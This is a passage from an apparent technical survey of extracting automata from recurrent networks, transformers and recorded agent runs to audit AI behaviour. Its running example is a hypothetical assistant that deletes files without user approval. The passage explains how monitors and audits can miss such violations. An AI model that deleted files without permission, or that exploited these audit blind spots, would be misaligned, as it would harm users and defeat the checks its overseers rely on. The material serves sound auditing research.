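However, these success rates compare the automaton with the grammar, while an auditor needs to compare it with the network, and the two comparisons can give different results. Wang and colleagues also trained two small networks, with nine hidden units each, that classified every test string of up to 15 symbols correctly. The automata extracted from them misclassified 7% and 2% of those strings. On strings of up to 200 symbols, though, the automata made fewer mistakes than the networks. This may be useful to someone who wants a better classifier, but an auditor who relied on such an automaton would miss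 the mistakes that only the network makes.

*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) tested several architectures on the Tomita grammars and found that, for most architectures, extraction was less successful on more complex grammars.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, avoid choosing the number of groups in advance. They first build a *prefix tree*, an automaton with a separate state for every beginning of every recorded string. This tree reproduces the network's answers on those strings but cannot accept any others. They then merge two states if both of these conditions hold:

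- The network accepts both prefixes or rejects both.
- The cosine of the angle between the two state vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance.

Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings of any length. A final minimisation removes redundant states.

With a tolerance of κ = 0.01 and only 300 strings of length 10, the method recovered the correct automaton for six of the seven Tomita grammars in every run. For the seventh, it succeeded in three of five runs and averaged 99.62% accuracy, while a k-means baseline with 20 groups averaged 57.35%. With κ = 0.5, the method merged so many states that its automaton for the language of repetitions of ab accepted only the empty string.

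Even the strict tolerance can fail on the faulty assistant. Here the network accepts a history if the assistant would carry out a request made next, so it rejects both the empty history and the history d. The cosine between their vectors is about 0.994, so the method may merge their states. On the input d, the merged state leads both to itself and to the state for two refusals. Merrill and Tsilivis note that merging can produce such a *nondeterministic* automaton, which accepts if any of its possible paths ends in an accepting state. After a single refusal, this automaton could already be in the state for two refusals, so it predicts that the assistant will carry out the second request, which the real assistant refuses.

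The majority rule hid a real violation, while keeping both transitions produces a false alarm. For a safety check, the false alarm is less harmful because the auditor can test it on the system. The example also contradicts Merrill and Tsilivis's statement that the first condition preserves the network's answers on all recorded strings. Their statement holds only if merging creates no such conflicting transitions.

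Merrill and Tsilivis's theoretical justification concerns *saturated* networks, in which every hidden unit is close to −1 or 1. Each combination of signs then acts as a discrete state, and rounding the vectors gives a finite automaton. They prove that if two vectors are close enough to saturation and to each other, they round to the same state. With 100 units and κ = 0.01, each vector, scaled to length 1, must be within about 0.03 of its rounded version. But the theorem describes the rounded network, which does not have the fault in the example. All three locked vectors round to (−1, 1), so the rounded network no longer counts refusals.

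Longer training seems to make rounding more reasonable. Merrill and Tsilivis compared the same network after 2 and 20 passes through its training data. It was 100% accurate on the development set both times, but extracting a correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20 passes. For six of the seven languages, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall with further training. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that training gradually pulls together vectors that represent the same state.

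### Weighted automata by regression

Grouping assigns each vector to one state, whereas a weighted automaton keeps a list of numbers, so it can describe a system partway between two states. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) extends L* to networks whose output is a number. The observation table contains these numbers, and a new history needs its own row only if its outputs cannot be approximated by a weighted sum of the existing rows.

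Okudono and colleagues use the network's internal state to guide the search for counterexamples, which are histories for which the outputs of the network and the automaton differ by at least 0.05. They use regression to learn a function that converts the network's state vectors into the automaton's lists of numbers. If the converted vector for a history lies in a region that the search has already explored enough, they do not extend that history. Otherwise, they add its extensions to a queue and try the most promising first.

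The method was tested on LSTMs trained to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states. When the training sequences were uniformly random, the mean squared error was 4.4 × 10^−4 on outputs between 0 and 1. A simple breadth-first search that did not use the internal state was slightly more accurate and took about as long. Regression did better when the training data excluded certain patterns, probably because it wasted less time than breadth-first search on inputs unlike anything the network had seen.

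An auditor may need exactly those unusual inputs. The error figure is also an average, so the automaton could typically be wrong by about 0.02, or it could be completely wrong on one history in 2,300 and perfect on the rest.

Okudono and colleagues also trained a network on balanced parentheses, using a scoring scheme that no weighted automaton can reproduce at every depth. The automata extracted from this network handled nesting one or two levels deep, depending on how long the search continued in regions it had already visited. In the main experiments, the extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, so an auditor could at least test far more sequences on them in the same time.

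Natural language has a large vocabulary, and most words never occur in most groups of state vectors, so the transition table is largely empty. In 2022, Wei, Zhang and Sun proposed filling in the missing transitions and adjusting the known ones to take more account of context. This made weighted automata more accurate on two language datasets, but the filled-in transitions are estimates that have not been observed in any run of the network.

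### Markov chains and test coverage

*DeepStellar*, by Du, Xie and colleagues, uses state vectors to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a recurrent network. The method records the vectors that the training data produces and reduces them to a few dimensions with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. It then divides each dimension into equal intervals, so three dimensions with five intervals each give 125 cells. For each cell, the share of recorded transitions that lead to a given next cell becomes the probability of that transition. The cells and these probabilities form a Markov chain.

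Du and colleagues used the chain to compare two inputs by the cells each visits. The similarity is the number of cells visited by both, divided by the number visited by at least one. For recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", the similarity was 0.71, or 0.64 when they compared transitions instead of cells. They used such measures to detect *adversarial samples*, inputs altered slightly to cause an error, and caught 97% of these samples for image classifiers and 89% for speech recognisers.

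They also define five measures of coverage based on the chain's states and transitions. Searching for inputs that increased coverage produced three times as many adversarial samples as random testing. These results show that the cells capture something about the networks' behaviour, but a coverage percentage is meaningful only for a particular division into cells. In *DeepCruiser* (2018), a related system, the same 100 audio recordings covered a smaller share of the states when the grid was finer.

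Du and colleagues describe the chain as an over-approximation of the observed behaviour, because it contains every recorded path and new combinations of recorded steps. It does not over-approximate the network itself, because it lacks any transition that the training data never triggered. The chain also does not record which input caused a transition, and its probabilities depend on how often each input occurred. It is therefore better suited to finding unusual runs than to proving a rule about deletions and approvals.

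Principal component analysis can remove information an auditor needs. For the faulty assistant, one dimension keeps more than 99% of the variance, because the vectors vary mostly in their first number, between −0.9 and 0.9. The count of refusals is in the second number, which barely varies. A two-cell chain built from that one dimension would be identical for the correct and the faulty assistant. Each would move from locked to unlocked, and from unlocked to locked, with probability one third under the random inputs used above. *DeepCover* (2024) reports that using the network's output labels to help choose dimensions sometimes gives a better state machine.

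### Quantised game-playing policies

One can also change the network so that its memory takes only discrete values, instead of grouping vectors after training. Koul, Greydanus and Fern did this in 2019 for recurrent networks that play Atari games. They trained a small network called a *quantised bottleneck*, which compresses each memory vector into a short code of discrete values and reconstructs the vector from the code. A second bottleneck does the same for the features the game-playing network extracts from the screen. They inserted both bottlenecks into the original network and trained it further so that it could play using the compressed values.

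Each memory code that occurs during play becomes a state of the automaton, and each screen code becomes an input symbol. A code of 64 three-valued units could take about 3.4 × 10^30 values, but the network uses only a tiny fraction of them. After minimisation, three memory states and ten input symbols were enough for a perfect score in Pong. Compression lowered the scores in Breakout and Space Invaders.

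The automaton describes the modified network, so its findings apply to the original only to the extent that the two networks play alike. Equal scores are weak evidence of this, because different strategies can produce the same score. If an auditor modified the file-deleting assistant in this way, the further training could remove a fault or introduce one.

In 2021, Danesh, Koul, Fern and Khorram found that minimising these machines can merge states with different meanings, which makes the machines harder to interpret. For example, the correct assistant is locked at the start because it has received no approval, and locked after a deletion because it has used its approval up. Minimisation correctly merges these two states because the assistant behaves identically from either one, but an auditor might want to know which it was in. Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the larger machine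 and simplified it in ways that preserved the policy's main decision points. They also added a tool that shows which parts of an observation influenced a decision. In case studies of seven Atari games and three control tasks, their approach revealed patterns that the minimal machines had obscured.

Minimisation can also go wrong when a table built from recorded play has gaps. If an input never occurred in one state during recording, an algorithm may merge that state with one that responds to the input differently. The smallest table that fits the records then relies on guesses for the missing entries.

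### Belief states

Sometimes the vectors do not form separate groups at all, because the network is tracking a probability. The tiger problem from the section on probabilistic outputs, where listening indicates the correct door 85% of the time, gives a simple case. Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left, given everything heard so far. After another sound from the left, it becomes

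b_new = 0.85b / (0.85b + 0.15(1 − b)).

This probability is called a *belief state*. Starting from 0.5, one sound from the left raises it to 0.85, a second to about 0.970 and a third to about 0.995. A sound from the right cancels one from the left, so the belief state depends only on the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right. This difference can be any integer, and each value gives a different prediction, so exact equivalence produces infinitely many classes.

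An automaton that stops counting once the difference reaches 3 in either direction needs only seven states. If it has counted correctly so far, its next prediction is always within 0.004 of the correct one. But if ten sounds come from the left and then six from the right, the automaton stops at 3 and then counts down to −3, so it gives a probability of 0.15 that the next sound comes from the left. The true difference is 4, and the correct probability is 0.85. Such a sequence is rare if the tiger makes the sounds, but an adversary who controls the inputs can produce it deliberately. The two numbers b and 1 − b describe every case exactly, which is why the weighted automata of low Hankel rank discussed earlier can avoid the errors of a finite grouping.

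In 2024, Shai and colleagues found that transformers learn to represent beliefs of this kind. They trained small transformers to predict sequences generated by *hidden Markov processes*, in which an unobserved state changes at random and influences each symbol. They calculated the correct belief state after each history and fitted a linear function from each transformer's activations to these beliefs. When a process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For one such process, the set of possible points is a fractal, and the linear function recovered its shape from the activations. In some cases, the information about beliefs was spread over several layers. The activations also distinguished beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

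In 2025, Piotrowski and colleagues studied how a transformer calculates these beliefs. A recurrent network can update its belief after each symbol, but attention has to combine information from many earlier positions in parallel. The researchers found that the first attention layer performs a restricted version of the update, so its activations have a different geometry. Later layers refine this geometry.

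These experiments show that a network can naturally learn a continuous summary, even from a process with only three hidden states. When it does, no finite grouping can reproduce every prediction in exact arithmetic, although an auditor can still divide the predictions into cells, as described earlier. But the experiments use small models and processes whose hidden states the researchers know, so they do not show that a deployed assistant's internal states encode a neat belief about whether the user has approved a deletion. A good linear fit also does not prove that the transformer uses the belief to produce its output.

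### Transformers and other current architectures

The procedure for recurrent networks carries over to state-space models because their state has a fixed size, but the auditor has to record each layer's state rather than the output it passes to the next layer. Suppose a layer stores whether an approval is available, but this affects its output only when a request arrives. After an unrelated message, the layer's outputs are the same whether the assistant is locked or unlocked. Grouping the outputs would therefore merge these two conditions, which grouping the stored states of all layers would keep separate.

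This problem is worse in transformers, because the vector at the latest position is only part of what the cache contains. After the histories a, n and n, n, this vector may encode little more than the last, unrelated message, even though the assistant will carry out a request after the first history and refuse it after the second. Grouping these vectors doesn't produce a right congruence, because two histories in the same group can end up in different groups after the same input.

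A transformer can be built so that grouping would work better. In Li and Cotterell's proof, each position has a separate coordinate for each condition, such as whether a certain symbol has occurred before. Training does not have to produce this arrangement, as the overlapping states in their trained transformers showed. In 2024, Adriaensen and Maene extracted automata from small transformers trained on regular languages. They also found failures in which attention saturated and the transformer misidentified the symbols that determine the state.

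Another approach ignores the internal state and gives the automaton a more suitable form of memory. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, learn *register automata*, which have finitely many states and a few registers that store input values for later comparison. They use the network only to label examples, so the method applies to both LSTMs and transformers. They point out that dividing numerical inputs into a finite alphabet can hide comparisons between them, such as whether each peak in a share price is higher than the last. For the assistant, a register could store the number of the approved file and compare it with the number in the next request, which the alphabet of a, d and n does not allow. However, their algorithm for testing whether small changes to an input alter the automaton's answer takes polynomial time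 only for a fixed number of registers, and its running time is exponential in that number.

*Latent-reasoning models* make internal access more important. Such a model can feed a hidden vector back as its next input instead of writing a word, so some of its intermediate steps leave no text for an auditor to read. The loop resembles a recurrent network, and an auditor could record the vectors and group them. But if the model is a transformer, each step also adds to the cache, and the same vector can lead to different behaviour if the cache differs. To restore the model at an intermediate step and test a continuation, the auditor would have to save both the vector and the cache.

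## Building an automaton from recorded runs of AI agents

An auditor who has only logs cannot send the system new inputs or read its state vectors. But logs can hold thousands of long runs of a real agent, and since 2025 several groups have built automata from them. Every such method requires choosing an alphabet abstraction, which maps each message, tool call or observation to a symbol, and a merging rule, which determines which histories share a state.

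If the alphabet gives two kinds of event the same symbol, no merging rule can separate them later. For example, if the log records "Yes, go ahead" as an ordinary user message, approvals get the same symbol as unrelated messages, and identical records will sometimes precede a deletion and sometimes a refusal. If the alphabet is so fine that every wording has its own symbol, hardly any two runs begin alike, so the auditor sees most histories only once and has little evidence for merging any of them.

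Agent logs usually mix inputs and actions in one sequence, so the automaton for the file-deleting assistant again needs the alphabet a, n, d1 and d0. Here d1 is a request the assistant carried out, and d0 is one it refused.

### Gold's theorem

A log contains sequences that a system produced, but no examples of sequences it could never produce. Learning theorists call the logged sequences *positive examples*, meaning that they belong to the language being learned. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no method can learn every regular language from positive examples alone, even with an endless supply of them. Here, a method learns a language if it revises its guess after each example and eventually settles on the right language for good.

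For example, let L_k be the language of all sequences of one to k unrelated messages, and let L be the language of all such sequences of any length. Suppose a method can learn every L_k. We show it all the sequences in L_1 repeatedly until its guess is L_1, then do the same with L_2, L_3 and so on. Every example belongs to L, and every sequence in L eventually appears, but the method never stops changing its guess, so it cannot learn L.

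Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) cite Gold's result in *Automata from Agent Traces*, but argue that the problem is tractable because agents choose from a limited set of tools. A limited set of tools is not enough, however, because the argument above holds even for an alphabet of one symbol. The auditor has to add an assumption to compensate for the missing negative examples.

One can assume that the system is deterministic. A record of a, d1 then also rules out a, d0. If every history eventually appears in the logs with its outputs, the smallest Mealy machine that fits the logs will eventually be correct. This approach does not work for an agent that sometimes carries out a request and sometimes refuses it after the same history.

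The auditor can also restrict the kind of automaton, for example to one in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Such an automaton is a list of the pairs of symbols that can occur in succession. The list is finite, so with enough logs the auditor will complete it. Cho and colleagues in effect use this restriction.

If the auditor assumes that the runs are independent random samples from a fixed distribution, the absence of a continuation is evidence that it is rare. For example, if the assistant deleted a file with probability 0.05 after a given history, the chance of seeing no deletion in 200 runs that reached that history would be less than 1 in 28,000.

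### Prefix trees and Alergia

Alergia, an algorithm that Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, relies on random sampling. It starts with a prefix tree of the recorded runs, like the one that Merrill and Tsilivis build, and stores at each state how many runs reached it and how many continued with each symbol. Suppose that the assistant's logs give these counts:

| History | Runs that reached it | Runs that continued with d1 | Share |
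|---|---|---|---|
| a | 400 | 130 | 32.5% |
| a, n | 100 | 31 | 31% |
| n | 400 | 1 | 0.25% |

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of runs that reached two states, and f₁ and f₂ the numbers that continued with a certain symbol. Alergia treats the two shares as compatible if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed share is likely to be from the true probability. The auditor chooses α, and a smaller α produces more merging. Alergia repeats the test for every symbol, for the share of runs that end in each state, and for each pair of states reached from the original two by the same continuation. It merges the original two only if all these tests pass.

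With α = 0.05, the square root is about 1.358. The shares for a and for a, n differ by 0.015, which is below the limit of 0.204, so this test allows a merge. The shares for a, n and for n differ by 0.3075, which exceeds the same limit, so Alergia keeps these states apart even though both histories end in n. It thus distinguishes unlocked from locked histories without being given the rule. The single unapproved deletion also remains in the model, as a transition with probability 0.0025.

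The result depends heavily on the amount of data. If only 20 runs had reached each state, the limit would be 0.61, and the test would allow Alergia to merge locked and unlocked histories. With about 33,000 runs through each, a difference of 0.015 would separate a from a, n, although an auditor would have no reason to distinguish them. Cho and colleagues found more states with more data. On datasets of at most 500 runs, Alergia produced 8 to 12 states, about as many as their own method. On 7,735 recordings of phone use with only six kinds of action, it produced 24.

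### Merging by the last activity

Cho and colleagues' own rule does not use the counts. They first map each message in a run to an *activity*. If the message contains a tool call, the activity is the tool's name. Otherwise it is the message's action tag or command or, if there is neither, the sender's role and the type of content. They then build the prefix tree and merge all states that the same activity leads to.

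Grouping histories by their last activity gives a right congruence, because adding the same activity to any two histories gives them the same last activity. Histories in the same class may continue differently, so a merged state allows every continuation that followed any of its members. The automaton therefore accepts every recorded run and usually many others.

A final step removes any transition that occurs exactly once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state. Cho and colleagues do this to remove one-off digressions, but in an audit, such a digression could be the violation. For example, if the logs contain only one deletion at the start of a run, before any approval, this step removes it from the automaton.

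They applied the method to twelve public datasets, using 80% of the runs to build each automaton and 20% to test it. The table also shows how many states Alergia needed. The last column gives the AUROC of a separate classifier that predicts whether a run failed. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

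| Dataset | Agent's work | Runs | States | States with Alergia | Failure prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 25 | 35 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith | Coding | 500 | 10 | 10 | 0.703 |
| WebArena | Web tasks | 8,337 | 25 | 149 | 0.903 |
| Mind2Web | Web tasks | 500 | 8 | 8 | – |
| AgentNet | Desktop computer | 5,000 | 25 | 45 | 0.890 |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer | 2,166 | 27 | 31 | 0.774 |
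| GUI-Odyssey | Mobile phone | 7,735 | 7 | 24 | – |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 18 | 23 | 0.864 |
| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 25 | 0.779 |
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 75 | 0.941 |
| ATBench | Mixed, labelled safe or unsafe | 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 0.894 |
| Who_and_When | Teams of agents | 184 | 9 | 12 | – |

Cho and colleagues measure agreement with *replay fitness*, the share of a run's symbols for which the automaton has a transition, averaged over the test runs. This average was at least 0.997 on every dataset. Building an automaton took at most 110 milliseconds.

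Cho and colleagues also used the automata to help the language model GPT-4.1-mini predict the next recorded activity. Given the transition probabilities from the current state, the model predicted better than it did with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that summarises successful runs. The improvement ranged from 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points over eight datasets.

### How much the small automata explain

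Merging by last activity always produces one state per activity plus a start state, so the number of states is not a finding about the agents. The alphabets have 6 to 42 activities, so the automata have 7 to 43 states. The number of states was the same for every random split of the data, as it must be if every activity appears in each training set.

High replay fitness is also easy to achieve. A one-state automaton that allows everything has a fitness of 1, and one of the baseline algorithms, EDSM, produced such an automaton because it had no negative examples to stop it merging states. Fitness also doesn't show whether the alphabet is suitable. When Cho and colleagues reduced the SWE-agent alphabet to two symbols, which record only who sent each message, fitness was 1.000. Even their normal alphabet for this dataset groups 175 commands into seven broad categories such as "search" and "execute",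 so it has no separate symbol for deleting a file.

Cho and colleagues therefore also tested what the automata reject. On the datasets they tested, the automata rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of real runs with their activities shuffled. They rejected a smaller share of runs with one activity removed, from only 61% for the telecom automaton up to 98% on other datasets. For the file-deleting assistant, removing the approval from a, d1 produces an unapproved deletion, which an auditor would particularly want to catch.

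Cho and colleagues report 15 to 3,036 times fewer states than RPNI, but the comparison is less informative than it looks because their version of RPNI usually ran out of time after two minutes with most of the prefix tree unmerged. Textbook RPNI merges two states unless the result would accept a negative example, so with no negative examples it should end with one state, as EDSM did.

Alergia is the fairer baseline. Its automata had about the same fitness as those of Cho and colleagues, but up to six times as many states. Cho and colleagues gave both kinds of automaton to the same failure classifier, and their own led to better predictions in eight of nine comparisons. They attribute this to their automata having more observations per state.

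When used to predict the next activity, the automaton is a first-order Markov chain, which linguists call a bigram model. Its prediction depends only on the current activity. Cho and colleagues confirmed that the automaton and a bigram model give practically identical predictions, differing by at most 0.0009 bits per step on all twelve datasets.

Fitness also does not predict failure. Alone, it gave an AUROC of about 0.50, because failed runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones. The much higher figures in the table come from a classifier that also receives message lengths, error rates and timing for each state, and measures of how improbable the run's transitions were. On SWE-agent, the transition probabilities alone gave an AUROC of 0.452, slightly worse than chance. In another comparison on this dataset, a simple classifier reached 0.813 with features from the automaton's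 states and 0.793 with features from the activity sequence alone. Part of that small gain may come from the message contents, which only the state features include.

A monitor that used the automaton to flag failing SWE-agent runs caught 95.5% of them, on average after about a third of the run, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.904. Flagging every run gives a slightly higher score, 0.914, because 84.3% of these runs fail.

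The automaton built from successful SWE-agent runs has 9 states, and the one built from failed runs has 25. The 16 states that only failed runs reach come from rare ways the extraction rule parsed a tool's output, so they may reflect the rule as much as the agent. For the tau2-bench tasks, the automata for successful and failed runs have the same structure.

#### One automaton for four language models

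The tau2-bench runs come from four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One automaton built from all their runs replays each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the automaton's structure more than the language model does.

The perfect score is weak evidence, because the automaton contains transitions from all four models. A better test is to build the automaton from one model's runs and replay another's on it. Average fitness was then 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models' structures are similar. One reason is that the surrounding software fixes much of the order of steps. For example, after the agent writes to the customer, the customer has to reply before the agent can call a tool.

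An auditor therefore could not rely on replay to detect that a developer had replaced one model with another. The probabilities differ more between models than the structure does. A failure classifier trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.877 on that model and 0.786 on the others.

### An approval followed by an unrelated message

Merging by last activity puts the history a, n in the same class as the history n, although the assistant should carry out a deletion request after the first and refuse it after the second. If the assistant follows its rule and the logs contain every possible pair of symbols at least twice, the automaton has five states and 16 transitions. Both d1 and d0 are possible from the state for n, so the automaton allows the sequence n, d1 from the start, which is an unapproved deletion that the assistant never makes.

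Suppose the assistant is faulty and skips the check for approval in one in ten requests that follow an unrelated message. The automaton has the same 16 transitions, but their probabilities change. If users send a, n and requests equally often, the correct assistant carries out 50% of requests that follow an unrelated message, and the faulty one carries out 55%. But the correct assistant would also reach 55% if its users sent 11 approvals for every 9 requests, so the auditor cannot tell a fault from a change in the users' habits.

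Some faults do show up. For example, an assistant that keeps deleting after a single approval produces d1 twice in a row, which the correct assistant never does.

Using the last two activities instead of one distinguishes an approval followed by an unrelated message (a, n) from a single unrelated message (n), but not a, n, n from n, n, n. For any fixed k, the last k activities are the same after an approval and k unrelated messages as after k + 1 unrelated messages. So no fixed window is long enough to always show whether there was an approval, for the same reason that local attention was not enough for a transformer.

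The auditor can instead solve this problem by changing the alphabet. While reading the log, they can use one symbol for an unrelated message that arrives when an approval is available and another symbol for an unrelated message that arrives when no approval is available. Merging by last activity then keeps the two situations separate, and d1 after the second symbol is a violation. But the auditor has to run the two-state machine over the log to choose the symbols, so they must already know the rule. This method will not reveal a hidden condition such as the count of refusals in the earlier faulty assistant.

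Auditing can require longer histories even when they do not improve failure prediction. Cho and colleagues found that the mean AUROC for failure prediction fell by 0.021 when they based their measures of improbable transitions on the last two activities. Using two activities spreads the same data over more contexts, which makes the probabilities less reliable. The experiment also measured only how well task failure could be predicted, averaged over many runs. A rule about approvals can depend on one event far back in the history, and a rare violation would hardly affect the average.

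Longer histories helped to predict the next activity. The automaton's cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the next activity is, averaged 0.93 bits across five datasets. The best method used the automaton's state and up to seven previous activities, and reduced the average to 0.73 bits.

### Categories proposed by a language model

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to choose the alphabet and Alergia to merge histories. Their case study is a penetration-testing agent, which looks for security weaknesses with permission. The agent's task was to gain administrator rights on 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. The researchers recorded 20 runs on each machine, with at most 20 turns per run.

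The language model reads the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the machine's responses. It then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it rereads each run and assigns every step a pair of categories, one for the action and one for the response. These pairs label the states of a Markov chain, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learn a separate chain for each machine.

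The chains showed habits that are hard to see in a single log. On one machine, the agent usually began by gathering information, which often led to a malformed command. After finding the weakness it needed, the agent used it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise explored further before succeeding. For another machine, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced the chain from 57 states to seven by keeping only the shortest paths to success. The smaller graph showed which piece of information the agent's success depended on.

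Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the chains to guide weaker language models. The chain tracked the current situation and suggested one step at a time. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts with this help and in 1 of 60 without it. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 3 successes to 17, but a fixed summary of the most common path reduced its successes to one. The chains therefore contain useful information, although part of the improvement may come from the stronger model's frequent commands, which the researchers stored with the chains.

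#### Limits of the case study

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It covers one agent in one field, and they have yet to test whether people understand the chains or find them useful. They also don't report how well the chains fit new runs. On the machine where every observed path led to success, 20 runs leave considerable uncertainty about the agent's failure rate. An agent that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 independent runs.

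The paper argues that Alergia can infer hidden states from differences in later behaviour, but the runs provide little data for this. Twenty runs of 20 turns contain at most 400 steps, so a chain of 57 states has on average about seven visits per state. For two states with seven visits each, Alergia's limit on the difference between two shares is 1.03 at α = 0.05. Shares cannot differ by more than 1, so the test cannot keep these states apart. Since only states with the same label can merge, many of the 57 states are probably separate because their labels differ, not because Alergia detected hidden differences.

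The labels can also hide violations from a safety audit, because the language model is given the whole run when it assigns them. Suppose a user tells the file-deleting assistant "That's fine" about something else, and the assistant then deletes a file. If the language model's input includes the deletion, it may label the message as an approval, and the audit would miss the violation. An auditor can avoid this by giving the language model only the messages up to the one it is labelling, and checking a sample of labels by hand.

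### States from recorded variables

If the logs include the agent's internal variables, the auditor does not have to infer the state from the activities alone. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) uses rules that a developer writes by hand to map the agent's raw inputs and outputs to formal events and states. While the agent runs, the program uses these to learn a *Markov decision process*, which is a Markov chain with a choice of actions in each state. A developer who knows that approvals matter can include them in the rules, but has to revise the rules when the agent's tools or memory change.

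*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written rules with a decision tree. At each tool call, its program records variables the developer has selected, such as the number of files written so far. The tree branches on yes-or-no tests of these variables, such as whether any files have been written, and each leaf is one state of the model.

The program chooses the question that most reduces uncertainty about the agent's next action, measured as entropy. Suppose that the log contains 100 snapshots of the assistant, 50 of them with an approval available. The next action is a deletion in 20 of those 50 and in none of the others. The entropy is 0.72 bits before the split. Asking whether an approval is available lowers the average to 0.49 bits, a gain of about 0.24 bits. If no other question gains more, the tree separates locked from unlocked snapshots, however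 many unrelated messages have come since the approval.

The tree can miss this distinction in two ways. First, it cannot split on the variable that holds the approval if the developer did not select that variable. Second, the tree predicts only the next action, while Nerode equivalence depends on every continuation. If the assistant always looks up a file before deciding whether to delete it, its next action after a request is the same with or without an approval. Splitting on the approval at that point does not improve the prediction, even though the approval determines what happens one step later.

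Koohestani and colleagues plan to correct such errors by refining the model. If a check finds a violation that no recorded run supports, the program would split the responsible state and check again. They have not yet implemented this for probabilistic models. They tested the rest of the method on 1,000 artificial runs of reading and writing files and another 1,000 with inserted anomalies. The method detected runs with unusual lengths or unusual proportions of reading and writing, but checking the proportions also caused many false alarms. The researchers suspect that some states combine behaviour that the model should separate.

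Two other methods also reduce agent runs to Markov chains. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the states with hand-written conditions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) converts each step into a vector and clusters the vectors into labels such as "plan" or "tool result".

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) compares two to ten successful runs and keeps only the states that every successful run must visit, leaving out optional ones such as loading screens. Suppose an assistant deletes files, and its users gave approval in every example. The method would list approval as an essential step, but an assistant that deletes files with or without approval could have produced the same examples, because none of them includes a request without approval.

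## Testing whether the automaton matches the system

An automaton built from queries, state vectors or logs is a hypothesis about the system, and every method described so far can produce one with too few states. Before relying on it, the auditor has to find out how well it agrees with the system. This can mean three different things:

- On what share of the inputs that users typically send do the automaton and the system agree?
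- Do they agree on every history up to a certain length?
- Do they agree on all histories?

The auditor can answer the question about typical inputs by random sampling. If the system is deterministic and the length limit is low, the auditor can also run every history up to that length. With three input symbols, there are 59,049 histories of ten inputs, and running them covers all shorter histories too, because the auditor sees the output at every step. At ten seconds per run, this takes about a week, but running all histories of 20 inputs would take about 1,100 years. To establish agreement on all histories of any length, the auditor needs an assumption about the system as well as tests.

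### What fidelity measures

A fidelity figure, the share of inputs on which the automaton and the system agree, means little unless the auditor also states what distribution the inputs were drawn from and what counts as one input.

Suppose that every conversation with the file-deleting assistant has 100 messages, including one approved and one unapproved request. No one-state automaton can represent the approval rule, but one that never deletes anything gives the wrong output only for the approved request. Its fidelity is 99% if the auditor counts single messages, 50% if they count only requests, and 0% if they count whole conversations.

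The sampling rule for equivalence queries has the same limitation. Replay fitness is an even weaker test, because an automaton that allows any behaviour gets a perfect score.

### The boundary between two states

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that next-step accuracy can be badly misleading. It studies models that predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a known DFA, such as the legal moves in a game, and tests whether they have recovered the DFA. It proves that a model recovers the DFA completely if and only if, after every valid history, the model allows exactly the valid next symbols. But a model that is almost always right about the next symbol can still be very far from recovering the DFA.

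Their example is a simplified game of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 treats all states as the same. Yet if each column can hold 1,000 discs, this model suggests only valid moves in more than 99% of states, because a column is rarely full.

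Finding such errors requires looking further ahead. Vafa and colleagues define the *Myhill-Nerode interior* of two states, q₁ and q₂, as the set of sequences valid from both. The *Myhill-Nerode boundary* contains the sequences that are valid from q₁ but become invalid from q₂ at the last symbol. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, the shortest sequence in the boundary has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards.

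For the assistant, the boundary between Unlocked and Locked is easy to find. It consists of the sequences (d1), (n, d1), (n, n, d1) and so on, where n is an unrelated message and d1 is, as before, a deletion request the assistant carried out. No sequence in the boundary contains an approval, because an approval leads to the same state from both Unlocked and Locked.

Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests. Both need a rule for deciding which sequences a model accepts. In the main experiments, the model accepts a sequence if it gives every symbol a probability above 0.01.

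- *Sequence compression* takes two histories that lead to the same state of the DFA. The model should accept the same continuations after both. A pair scores 1 if it does and 0 if any continuation is acceptable after one history but not after the other.
- *Sequence distinction* takes two histories that lead to different states. *Recall* is the share of the true boundary that the model also accepts after one history and rejects after the other. *Precision* is the share of the model's own boundary that is correct according to the DFA.

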